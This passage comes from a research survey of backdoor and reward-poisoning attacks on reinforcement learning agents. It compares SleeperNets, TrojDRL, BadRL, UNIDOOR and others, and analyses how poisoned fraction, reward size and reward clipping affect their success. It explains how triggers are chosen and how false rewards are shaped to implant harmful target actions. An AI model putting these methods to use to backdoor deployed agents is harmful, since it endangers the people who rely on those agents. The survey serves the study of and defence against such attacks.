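Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action).

This is the margin that the target action must overcome. The attacker estimates it in advance on a simulator of the game, and considers only states where a reference policy would take a particular action. During training, the attacker poisons such a state if its attack value is among the top k% seen so far, and stops when the budget runs out. The attacker uses the same rule to choose the states in which to show the trigger once the agent is in use.

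BadRL sets the altered reward to plus or minus the smallest positive reward in the game. Its main version also forces actions and adjusts the trigger so that network updates from triggered and ordinary states point in similar directions. Learning the game then helps preserve the backdoor instead of erasing it.

The table compares BadRL with TrojDRL at these very small budgets, listing BadRL first in each pair. Score loss is relative to a normally trained agent, and the last column gives the share of test states in which the attacker showed the trigger.

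| Game | Training steps poisoned | Attack success rate | Loss of score under attack | Test states with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% / 99.4% | 100% / 87.8% | 4.7% / 12.5% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% / 26.8% | 84.9% / 3.1% | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.002% | 100% / 35.3% | 75.9% / 5.4% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% / 15.9% | 76.1% / 32.6% | 4.9% / 8.6% |

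TrojDRL had succeeded almost every time with about ten times as many poisoned states. With the smaller number, it still worked in Pong but mostly failed in the other three games, so having few poisoned states does limit a simple attack. BadRL's agents also kept at least 94% of a normal agent's score when the trigger was absent, compared with 78% for TrojDRL's agents in their worst game, Q*bert.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing states carefully, because BadRL also uses a better trigger. Cui and colleagues found that both the adjusted trigger and the forced actions made the attack more effective. Choosing states with a high attack value also has a drawback. The agent has a strong reason not to take the target action in these states, so a small false reward is least likely to change its choice there.

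### When a fixed reward is not enough

In both attacks, the false reward is a fixed +c for the target action and −c for any other, so the target action leads by 2c in immediate reward. The agent will still prefer another action if the target action reduces its discounted later rewards by more than 2c. A single bad move in an Atari game often reduces them by less than that, since the agent can usually recover on the next step. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun and colleagues, describes two small tasks in which fixed rewards fail for any choice of c.

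In one task, the target action leads to no further reward. The alternative leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent goes on earning c at every step. When the trigger is present at the start, the two actions are worth:

- target action: c
- alternative: −c + γc / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the alternative is worth 8c, so the agent ignores the trigger. The target action is worth less than the alternative whenever γ is above 2/3. The paper gives the threshold as 1/2 because it does not discount the first of the later rewards. Increasing c does not solve the problem, because the rewards in the "Survive" state can be increased to match.

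The other task shows how a backdoor can spoil ordinary play. The agent chooses between a short and a long route to a finish worth c, and the long route passes through one extra state. An agent that has learned the backdoor earns c whenever the trigger appears, so the extra state offers an additional chance of a bonus. If β is the probability that a state carries the trigger, the routes are worth:

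- short route: γβc + γ²c
- long route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The long route is better when γ exceeds 1 − β, a familiar problem in which a bonus rewards the agent for prolonging an episode. With γ = 0.99, the attacker would have to poison more than 1% of states to make the long route better. At TrojDRL's 0.025%, γ would have to exceed 0.99975, so poisoning so few states largely preserves the agent's ordinary play in this task.

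### Rewards that cancel future value

SleeperNets solves both problems by making the false reward depend on what happens next. If V is the value of a state under the agent's current policy, the attacker makes two changes for each triggered state:

- In the triggered state, the reward becomes 1 − γV(next state) for the target action and −γV(next state) for any other action.
- On the step before, the attacker subtracts γV(triggered state) from the reward and adds γV(the same state without the trigger).

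The change to the reward in the triggered state cancels all the reward the agent will receive afterwards, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action 0, even if the target action leads to a very bad outcome. The change on the step before makes reaching a triggered state worth the same as reaching that state without the trigger, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger.

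Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, so an ordinary state is worth 100. It has already learned to take the target action in triggered states, which are therefore worth 1. If the next state is an ordinary one, the reward in a triggered state is 1 − 99 = −98 for the target action and −99 for the others. The reward on the step before becomes 1 − 0.99 + 99 = 99.01. Seen from that earlier step, the return is

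99.01 + 0.99 × (−98) + 0.99² × 100 = 100,

just as it would have been without the trigger. Even the action that the attacker wants earns a large negative reward. It wins because the others earn slightly less.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that under these rewards every policy keeps its true value in ordinary states, while its value in a triggered state equals the probability that it takes the target action. An optimal policy for the poisoned task therefore plays the real game optimally and always takes the target action in triggered states. Like similar results, this one concerns optimal policies, which deep reinforcement learning may not find.

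The attacker doesn't know V exactly, so SleeperNets waits for an episode to end and then estimates a state's value by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it. The attacker sets c, the size of the reward for obeying, and α, the share of future value to cancel. The attack also alters the reward on the previous step, so the share of altered rewards can be about twice the reported share of poisoned states.

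The example also shows that the perturbations can go far outside the task's normal range of rewards because they grow with the value of the task. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) note in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that attacks relying on such rewards fail once the developer enforces limits on rewards.

### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues used agents trained with PPO to compare SleeperNets with versions of the two earlier attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL. TrojDRL-W is the weak version of TrojDRL, which doesn't force the agent's actions. BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger instead of an adjusted one, so the comparison tests BadRL's choice of states and rewards but not the full-strength attack.

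Breakout and Q*bert are Atari games, and Car Racing is a simple driving game. In Highway Merge, the agent has to make room for a vehicle joining a motorway. In Safety Car, a simulated robot steers around obstacles, and Trade BTC simulates bitcoin trading. The target actions were potentially harmful, such as merging right into traffic or betting everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin.

Each figure is an average over three runs, using the better of two values of c. The last column gives the benign return ratio, capped at 100%. Each group of three lists the figures for SleeperNets, TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, in that order.

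| Task | Maximum share of states poisoned | Attack success rate | Benign return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 99.8% / 99.3% | 100% / 97.7% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 98.4% / 47.2% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 73.0% / 44.1% | 97.0% / 26.6% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 57.2% / 0.2% | 99.0% / 91.4% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% / 86.7% / 70.6% | 96.5% / 81.3% / 83.6% |
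| Trade BTC | 0.005% | 100% / 97.5% / 38.8% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

In the two Atari games, TrojDRL-W did almost as well as SleeperNets, so the earlier Atari results gave little indication of how poorly fixed rewards would perform elsewhere. The gap between the two attacks was widest in Highway Merge, where the target action can cause a collision and end the episode. In Car Racing, TrojDRL-W's success rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs, and the agents it poisoned lost most of their ordinary driving ability.

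BadRL-M failed in Highway Merge because it poisons only states with a high attack value, and very few states there had one. The attacker rarely poisoned anything, so the agent saw too few poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

SleeperNets differs from TrojDRL by editing episodes after they end and by cancelling future value. Tests with different values of α help separate the effects of these two changes. In Car Racing, success was only 22% to 23% when the attacker cancelled none of the future value in triggered states, but 97% to 100% when they cancelled all of it. In Highway Merge, the same change raised success from 83.5% to 99.3% at the higher of the two reward settings, but only from 28.5% to 33.5% at the lower one. Breakout and Safety Car reached 100% without any cancellation, which suggests that a fixed reward is enough where a single wrong action has modest consequences. Another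 Highway Merge test, which varied both c and the poisoned fraction, showed that SleeperNets succeeded with less of each than the other attacks needed.

All three attacks paused whenever their measured success rate reached 100%, so they often used less than the permitted budget. SleeperNets poisoned about 0.001% of states in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC. These figures apply to an attacker who can repeatedly test the agent during training.

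### Small changes to many rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, describe a backdoor attack that makes small changes throughout the agent's stored experience instead of large changes on a few steps. It alters only rewards during training. The triggers are unusual states that the agent can reach by itself, such as a cart position far to the right in CartPole, so the attacker doesn't need to insert them until the agent is in use.

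The attacker first trains a normal policy, then defines a target policy that copies it except in triggered states, where it takes a harmful action. The attack looks for the smallest squared changes to the rewards that satisfy

Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

for every other action a. This is essentially the problem that Ma and colleagues solved for stored data, but here the attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities. One neural network learns the perturbations while another learns the Q-values that they should produce. If the target action's value is too low, the attacker adds more to its reward, and once the value is high enough, the attacker reduces the addition.

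The researchers attacked a deep Q-learning agent in CartPole and PPO agents in Hopper and Walker2D, repeating each experiment five times. The table gives returns without and with the trigger for some of the ε values they tried.

| Task | Normal agent: without / with trigger | ε | Backdoored agent: without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 471 / 464 | 0.25 | 462 / 362 |
| CartPole | 471 / 464 | 4 | 468 / 136 |
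| Hopper | 3,486 / 3,449 | 0.5 | 3,410 / 610 |
| Hopper | 3,486 / 3,449 | 4 | 2,811 / 741 |
| Walker2D | 3,541 / 3,350 | 0.25 | 3,378 / 962 |
| Walker2D | 3,541 / 3,350 | 4 | 2,694 / 363 |

In the paper's headline results, the Hopper agent lost 82% of its return with the trigger and 2% without it, and the Walker2D agent lost 71% and 5%. These results come from different values of ε, chosen from six. A larger ε did not always make the backdoor stronger, and even the smallest, 0.01, reduced the Hopper agent's ordinary return by 23%.

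A separate test in CartPole compared the new attack with three simpler ones. All four left the agent's return close to the maximum of 500 without the trigger and reduced it to between 7 and 16 with it. The simpler attacks concentrated their changes in triggered states, where the measured perturbation was between 4.0 and 10.0. The new attack's perturbation was 1.64 in triggered states and 1.58 overall. It can influence the agent's choices in triggered states by altering rewards elsewhere, because those rewards contribute to the same Q-values.

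The paper does not report the poisoned fraction, and the method may alter every reward in the agent's memory. It therefore shows that backdoor attackers can also make smaller changes to rewards if they change a larger fraction of them, since this attack makes very many small changes where SleeperNets makes a few potentially enormous ones.

### Optimising the trigger

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simple false rewards and focused on the trigger. Their nine control tasks include CartPole, LunarLander and Hopper but no Atari games. Each observation in these tasks is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the trigger replaces one number with a fixed value.

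The attack has three parts:

- The attacker waits until the agent's ordinary performance stops improving. In Hopper, starting at once produced a strong backdoor but left the agent unable to learn the task.
- The attacker estimates how much each number in the observation influences the agent's actions, and picks the most influential one.
- The attacker uses the network's gradients to find the value of that number which most favours the target action.

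The attacker then shows this trigger during training and replaces the reward for the target action with a high one, such as the largest reward seen during the waiting period. The attacker also sometimes forces the agent to take the target action. The poisoned fraction varies because the attacker shows the trigger more often when the attack's success rate is low and less often when ordinary performance suffers.

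With PPO, the attack's success rate ranged from 87% to 100% across the nine tasks. The table shows results for three of these tasks, in the order TooBadRL, TrojDRL, BadRL. Normal performance is scaled so that the best observed return is 100% and the worst is 0%.

| Task | Attack success rate | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 94.8% / 51.4% / 93.4% | 94.4% / 100% / 100% |
| LunarLander | 86.6% / 34.0% / 79.4% | 94.5% / 99.0% / 94.7% |
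| Hopper | 98.3% / 98.7% / 74.3% | 94.1% / 60.6% / 98.3% |

In Hopper, TrojDRL planted an equally reliable backdoor but badly damaged the agent's ordinary performance, while BadRL preserved that performance but planted a less reliable backdoor. The higher figures that the paper's introduction calls success rates, such as 0.9994 for Acrobot, are scores from a separate test, and they combine attack success with normal performance.

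The learning algorithm affected success rates as much as the choice of attack did. TooBadRL's success rate was only 54% to 74% against agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method related to A3C. Those agents also performed worse on the tasks themselves, so the lower rate may reflect weaker learning in general rather than resistance to backdoors.

### How much of the effect comes from the rewards

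All of these methods except the attack by Zhang, Lu and colleagues change what the agent observes during training, and some also change what it does. Their results therefore don't isolate the effect of altered rewards. TrojDRL's weak attack worked about as well as its strong one in Breakout and Q*bert, so forced actions were not essential in those games. The choice of trigger can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues gave TooBadRL's trigger a random value and changed nothing else, the attack's combined score in Hopper fell from 0.98 to 0.16.

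An attacker may not need to alter rewards. Foley and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, made agents misbehave in chosen states of two Atari games by altering only a small fraction of their training observations. Daze, the simulator attack by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, relies on the task's true rewards. If the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, which usually earns a poor return in the real task. If the agent does take that action, the simulator lets it continue as though the trigger had never appeared, so the agent learns to follow the trigger. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, Daze matched or outperformed attacks that alter rewards.

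*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most of these experiments also give the attacker full control over what the agent observes. Its attack inserts triggers in the states where the agent's decision matters most. On a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the attack consistently outperformed existing backdoor attacks.

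## Measured effects of perturbation size and poisoned fraction

Few experiments vary only the size of the perturbations, or only the poisoned fraction, while keeping the task, the algorithm and the attack the same. Most of them find that as the size or fraction increases, the agent's behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes sharply over a narrow range, and then levels off.

### Larger penalties and lost return

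Xu and colleagues varied the penalty Δ in their action evasion and action inducing attacks, which penalise chosen actions. They used only tasks with a short list of actions, and they did not limit the number of altered steps or the total perturbation per episode. Small penalties had little effect on the true return of the best policy the agent found. Larger penalties reduced it more, up to a point where further increases made almost no difference. The uniformly random attack can use a positive or negative perturbation, and with one of these signs it had no effect at any size they tried.

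The plateau appears because an attack of this kind works by changing which policy looks best. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies:

| Policy | True return | Penalised actions per episode | Return the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10 | 100 − 10Δ |
| Y | 60 | 1 | 60 − Δ |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agent chooses X until Δ reaches about 4.4, then Y until Δ reaches 40, and then Z. Raising Δ from 2 to 4 has no effect, from 4 to 5 lowers the agent's true return by 40 points, and from 5 to 39 again has no effect. Above 40, the agent already follows the best policy that the attack leaves unpenalized, so a larger penalty cannot do more harm. In practice, learning is noisy and researchers average over several runs, so these steps appear as a smoother curve.

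The total perturbation also predicts the damage poorly in this example. At Δ = 4, the attacker changes the rewards by 40 in every episode and achieves nothing. At Δ = 50, the agent avoids the penalised actions, so the attacker barely changes the rewards once the agent has learned Z.

Xu and colleagues found a similar plateau when they varied the total perturbation allowed per episode for dueling DQN agents in Acrobot and MountainCar. Once the limit exceeded the gap between the best and worst possible returns, raising it further made little difference.

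Oversized rewards can also be part of a task. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) modified the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A normal seed gave a reward of 20 and added one square to the snake's length. A "drug" gave a larger reward but added more length, which made the rest of the game harder. In one version the drug gave 30 and added four squares, and in another it gave 120 and added eight.

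The agents ate similar amounts of the drug in both versions, slightly more than they ate of the normal seeds. A reward four times as large therefore had no visible effect on their choices. But the drug's harmful effect also doubled, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward size. The agents had also stopped improving at a mediocre level, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest they were stuck in a poor policy.

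The paper derives a sufficient but not necessary condition for addiction, and describes the larger reward as meeting it. On an 8 × 8 board with a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, the condition requires the drug to be worth more than 55 times as much as a seed. The larger reward was worth only 6 times as much, so the agents' behaviour doesn't test the condition.

### Larger rewards and backdoor success

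The most detailed sweep for backdoors comes from *SleeperNets*. Rathbun and colleagues used the driving task Highway Merge and allowed each attacker to poison up to 0.5% of states. They switched off SleeperNets' cancellation of future value in triggered states, so all three attacks gave a reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other in those states. Each figure is an average over three runs.

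| c | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: clean return | TrojDRL-W: success | TrojDRL-W: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 97.8% | 4.3% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.4% | 11.4% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 98.6% | 30.6% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 100% | 98.7% | 57.2% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 98.9% | 56.7% | 90.8% |

SleeperNets succeeded 28.5% of the time at c = 5 and was close to its maximum success rate at c = 20, with most of the improvement between c = 5 and c = 10. TrojDRL-W reached only 57.2% at c = 40, and larger rewards also reduced its agents' ordinary performance. The third attack, BadRL-M, never exceeded a 0.2% success rate.

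The comparison is imperfect because SleeperNets' published algorithm still adjusts the reward on the step before the trigger, which may make its total perturbation larger than TrojDRL-W's at the same c.

Three runs are also too few to establish the exact shape of TrojDRL-W's curve. Its success rate at c = 40 had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so the apparent plateau at 50 could be chance. Another table in the paper gives 17.3% instead of 30.6% for c = 30. At c = 10, the paper reports a mean of 4.3% and a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Three success rates with that mean can't vary that much, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

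Rathbun and colleagues also tried two values of c in each of their other tasks. They chose the lower value so that the older attacks had some success, and the higher one to avoid serious damage to ordinary performance. These are the results for TrojDRL-W:

| Task | c | Success | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 → 5 | 98.5% → 99.8% | 99.4% → 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 1 → 5 | 88.2% → 98.4% | 100% → 100% |
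| Car Racing | 5 → 10 | 18.1% → 73.0% | 96.2% → 26.6% |
| Safety Car | 0.5 → 1 | 71.7% → 86.7% | 78.2% → 81.3% |
| Trade BTC | 0.05 → 0.1 | 93.3% → 97.5% | 100% → 100% |

In Breakout, a reward five times as large had almost no effect because the attack already worked. In Car Racing, doubling the reward quadrupled the average success rate by pushing two of the three runs over a threshold. At c = 5, all three runs were close to 18%. At c = 10, the average was 73.0% with a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which is possible only if two runs were close to 100% and the third was still at about 19%.

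*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, which varied the fixed reward that TrojDRL uses across 38 backdoors in six control tasks. As the reward grew, backdoor success tended to rise and ordinary performance tended to fall. No single value worked for every task and backdoor.

They also compared reward rules from earlier attacks, keeping the rest of the attack the same. TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 make the target action's reward 2 higher than the others. Another rule adds 10 to the target action's reward and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The table gives backdoor success first and ordinary performance second, both averaged over three runs and over the backdoors tested in each task.

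| Task | Reward of +1 or −1 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 54.7% / 100% | 81.8% / 100% |
| Lunar Lander | 41.0% / 99.2% | 87.7% / 88.6% |
| Bipedal Walker | 88.3% / 97.2% | 99.8% / 50.8% |
| Hopper | 99.5% / 44.2% | 99.4% / 21.8% |
| Average of all 13 tests | 57.6% / 90.8% | 73.6% / 75.4% |

The bonus increased the target action's advantage about fivefold, but average attack success rose by only 16 percentage points, and ordinary performance fell by 15. In Hopper, the smaller reward had already produced an almost perfect backdoor, so the larger one only made the agent hop worse. In Acrobot, the larger reward produced a stronger backdoor without reducing ordinary performance.

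Because the best size varies so much, Ma and colleagues designed UNIDOOR to adjust the reward during training. The attacker increases it when the backdoor is too weak and reduces it when ordinary performance suffers. In three simulated robot tasks, the attack's success rate was 88.8% with this adjustment and 1.1% without it.

### Larger poisoned fractions

Performance can respond just as abruptly to the poisoned fraction. In Hopper, SAC's score under Xu and colleagues' action evasion attack collapsed between fractions of 0.5% and 2%. The spread in scores between runs was 165 at 0.5%, 1,134 at 1%, where the average had fallen partway, and 113 at 2%. One would expect this pattern if each run had its own threshold, with some runs failing at 1% and others only at a slightly higher fraction.

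In continuous tasks, an attacker can also change what share of the possible actions to penalise. Xu and colleagues tested this in Hopper with TD3, using a fixed penalty of 25 and no limit on the number of altered steps. Both attacks did more harm when they penalised a larger share, within the moderate range tested.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, generated 50 grids of 20 × 20 squares, with goals 20 to 25 steps from the start. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other step gave 0. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability p. The agents used SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate with the value of the next action actually taken instead of the highest value available.

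In one set of experiments, agents with fixed exploration rates trained for 1,000 episodes before the attack began. With p = 0.3, performance dropped sharply. Agents that took a few random actions partly recovered, but soft-max agents and those that never explored did not. When p was above 0.4, every agent lost its policy.

Reversing the sign of a fraction p of the goal rewards multiplies their average by 1 − 2p, so the same policy remains best until p reaches 0.5. The agents failed at smaller values of p because their learning rate of 0.125 lets recent rewards shift the estimates substantially. Ignoring the random slips in this task, the estimate for stepping into a goal worth 1 settles around 0.8 when p is 0.1 and fluctuates by about 0.15. When p is 0.3, it settles around 0.4 and fluctuates by about 0.24, so it sometimes falls below zero. The agent then avoids the goal and can correct the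 estimate only by exploring.

Too much exploration also made agents vulnerable. Agents with low but non-zero exploration reached a goal more often, so they kept receiving more true rewards than false ones. The most robust agents started with entirely random actions and reduced their exploration to zero over 5,000 episodes. They performed almost normally with p below 0.3, even when the attack began at the start of training. With p at 0.3 or 0.4, their policies got worse as exploration declined, and at 0.5 or above they failed throughout.

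Majadas and colleagues also counted how many rewards the attacker had to alter before the policy collapsed, and found that higher attack rates required fewer alterations in total. With p = 0.3, some agents withstood more than 1,000 alterations. With p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough, and attacking every time took about half as many. When the attacker reverses every goal reward, no true rewards correct the estimate, and six reversals in a row are enough to push an estimate of 1 below zero. The agent then stops reaching the goal, so there are no more goal rewards to alter.

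Backdoor attacks also have a threshold. Rathbun and colleagues varied the maximum poisoned fraction in Highway Merge with c fixed at 40. The paper's appendix appears to swap the labels for TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, so the table below uses the main text's labels.

| Maximum fraction | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: clean return | TrojDRL-W: success | TrojDRL-W: clean return | BadRL-M: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
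| 0.1% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 4.7% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 97.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 57.2% | 88.7% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 96.5% | 73.0% | 82.4% | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 98.0% | 92.1% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 77.4% | 83.9% | 64.8% | 37.4% |

SleeperNets went from almost no success to almost complete success when the poisoned fraction rose from 0.1% to 0.25%. TrojDRL-W improved more gradually and needed about ten times as much poisoning to pass 90% success. At a poisoned fraction of 5%, both attacks damaged ordinary performance, though SleeperNets' clean return varied widely between runs.

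The simulator attack Daze, which punishes the agent with spells of random actions instead of altering rewards, shows a similar decline at high poisoned fractions. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in Hopper with five runs per setting. With the longest punishment, the success rate was 95.2% at a fraction of 0.25%, 98.1% at 0.5%, 95.6% at 1% and 85.8% at 2%. With a shorter punishment, the rate fell from 89.3% at 0.5% to 55.0% at 2%. They conclude that the fraction only needs to be large enough, and that raising it further makes training less stable. Longer punishments generally made the backdoor more reliable.

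### Trading size against fraction

In the two-action task, an attacker who alters half as many rewards can compensate by changing each one twice as much. Comparing Highway Merge results across settings with a similar product of c and the maximum fraction tests whether the same is true of backdoors.

| c | Maximum fraction | Product | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL-W: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
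| 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 0.10 | 95.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 83.6% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 1.1% | 4.7% |

The first two settings have the same product of perturbation size and poisoned fraction, and SleeperNets gave similar results in both. The last two have nearly the same product, but the attack succeeded in most cases in one and almost never in the other. Larger rewards did not make up for a poisoned fraction of 0.1%, probably because training included too few examples of the trigger for the network to learn it.

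Performance changed little when Ma and colleagues used UNIDOOR to poison between one step in 64 and one step in 16. UNIDOOR raises its rewards when the backdoor is weak, so larger rewards may have compensated for having fewer poisoned steps.

Evidence from stored data also counts against a simple product rule. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that learned to control the simulated robot Walker2d from a fixed data set. They tried seven combinations of perturbation size and poisoned fraction, all with a product of about 0.005. For conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm, the loss of return ranged from 81.7% at one end of the series to 27.6% at the other. Their attack perturbs whole records rather than rewards alone, so the figures may not carry over to reward poisoning.

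Qiu and colleagues also compared ways of using the same attack budget. In the most harmful combination, random noise reduced CQL's return by 15%. Choosing the direction of each change deliberately but the records at random reduced it by 43%. Targeting the records with the largest temporal-difference errors (the gap between a Q-value estimate and its training target) reduced it by 75%, and making each change proportional to that error reduced it by 82%. How the attacker distributed the changes mattered about as much as the balance between size and fraction.

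### From changed actions to lost return

Backdoor success measures which action the agent chooses, but the same change in actions can have very different consequences. Ma and colleagues measured the damage from their backdoors by keeping the trigger on throughout an episode. In CartPole, an agent that normally balanced the pole for 495 steps dropped it after about 10. In Lunar Lander, the average score fell from 238 to −859. By contrast, in the bitcoin task used to test SleeperNets, an agent that makes one bad trade can correct it the next day.

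Return can also level off while behaviour keeps changing. Once a MountainCar agent never reaches the hilltop, making it take the wrong action more often can't lower its score. In their tests of attackable tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead measured the distance between the weights of the agent's network and the target policy's network. Two networks with quite different weights can choose the same actions, so this distance can't be converted into a success rate or a loss of return.

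Perturbation sizes also lack a common unit. In the tasks used by Xu and colleagues, the range of average rewards per step varies from 0.12 in Swimmer to 12 in HalfCheetah. Dividing perturbation sizes by this range makes them easier to compare, but two tasks with the same range can still have very different margins between their best and second-best actions.

Researchers also define the poisoned fraction differently. Xu and colleagues measure it as a share of all training steps, while Majadas and colleagues measure it as a share of the occasions on which the agent reaches a goal. Since the nearest goal is at least 20 steps away, Majadas and colleagues' p of 0.3 corresponds to at most 1.5% of all steps. That is close to the fraction at which the Hopper agents failed, but the two attacks are hardly equivalent, because the grid agent is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, whereas the Hopper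 agent is rewarded throughout the episode.

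## What happens when rewards are capped

Many of the attacks described so far used false rewards far outside the task's normal range. In Hopper, for example, the penalty was 25, although a well-trained agent earns only about 3.5 per step. Much training code clips rewards to a fixed range before passing them to the agent, so the agent would never receive such a large penalty. An attacker then can't make up for a small poisoned fraction with larger perturbations.

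### Why developers clip rewards

Reward clipping became common in deep reinforcement learning with DQN, for reasons unrelated to security. Atari scores vary widely in scale. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) contrasts Pong, where rewards lie between −1 and 1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a single ghost can earn 1,600 points. A learning rate that suits one game could make training unstable in the other. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This kept the network's errors on a similar scale across games, so the same learning rate worked for all seven they used.

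Another form of clipping changes only the rewards outside a set range. If the range is −1 to 1, a reward of 25 becomes 1, but a reward of 0.8 stays at 0.8.

Both forms discard information. Under Mnih and colleagues' rule, both actions in the two-action task earn 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer A even without an attacker. An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often rather than to maximise their sum. That suits many Atari games, but *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that clipping can hide important trade-offs in applications such as healthcare and drone control.

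An alternative to capping is normalisation, which divides rewards or values by a running estimate of their scale. Normalisation does little to limit an attacker unless it also forces the results into a fixed interval. Dividing every reward by the same number preserves their ratios, so a false reward 25 times as large as a true one is still 25 times as large afterwards. A few extreme false rewards can also inflate the estimated scale, which shrinks the true rewards.

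Another alternative compresses the learning targets. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the raw rewards in A3C and applies the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. If we ignore the last term, a target of 99 becomes 9 and a target of 9,999 becomes 99. An attacker gets much less from a huge reward than before, but a larger false reward still has a larger effect.

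### What a clipped reward can still do

Suppose the training code for the two-action task clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. A's true reward of 1 is at the top of the range, so an attacker can lower it by 2 but can't raise it. The attacker can raise B's reward of 0.8 by only 0.2. The table shows the effect of altering a fraction p of an action's rewards as much as the range allows.

| What the attacker does | A's average reward | B's average reward | B is better when |
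|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B's rewards to 1 | 1 | 0.8 + 0.2p | Never |
| Lowers A's rewards to −1 | 1 − 2p | 0.8 | p is above 10% |
| Both | 1 − 2p | 0.8 + 0.2p | p is above about 9.1% |

Without clipping, an attacker could succeed by subtracting more than 20 from each of just 1% of A's rewards. With clipping, altering 1% of them lowers A's average by at most 0.02, whatever number the attacker sends. To succeed, the attacker must therefore alter some minimum fraction of the rewards.

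That fraction applies only to A's rewards, so, as before, the attacker has to alter far fewer steps once the agent has switched to B.

Clipping also reduces the lasting effect of a single false reward. In the earlier example, adding 25 to one of B's rewards raised B's estimate from 9.8 to 12.3. With clipping, the agent receives 1 instead of 25.8, so the estimate rises only to 9.82 and stays below A's value of 10.

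DQN also clipped temporal-difference errors to between −1 and 1. This limits how far one record can move the network in a single update, though a poisoned record in the replay memory can still affect many updates.

Some attacks produce rewards that are already within the clipping range, so clipping doesn't change them. The constant shift that made a CartPole agent let its pole fall turned a reward of 1 into −0.1, which clipping to between −1 and 1 leaves unchanged. Reversing the sign of a goal reward of 1 gives −1, which is also within the range. Mnih and colleagues' rule can amplify a small perturbation. If an attacker changes a reward of 0 to 0.01 before clipping, the agent receives 1, the same as for eating a ghost worth 1,600 points.

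### One decision with a long future

A cap restricts backdoor attacks in a different way. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, by Rathbun and colleagues, illustrates this with a task with only one real decision. From the start state, one action leads to a state called "Prosper", where the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step forever. The attacker's target action ends the episode with no reward. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

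At γ = 0.99, the good path is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99. Suppose the attacker shows a trigger at the start and, as in TrojDRL, sets the immediate reward to +c for the target action and −c for the other. The two actions are then worth:

- target action: c
- good action: −c + 99

The target action is better only if c exceeds 49.5, about 50 times the largest true reward. SleeperNets sets its false rewards to cancel future value, so it would give the good action a reward of −99.

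If false rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can do no better than 1 for the target action and 0 for the good one. The target action is then worth 1 because no reward follows it, while the good action is still worth 99 because of later rewards, so the agent chooses the good action even when the trigger is present. Showing the trigger more often doesn't help the attacker, because the two values stay the same however many examples the agent sees. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, because more experience of that action doesn't raise its value.

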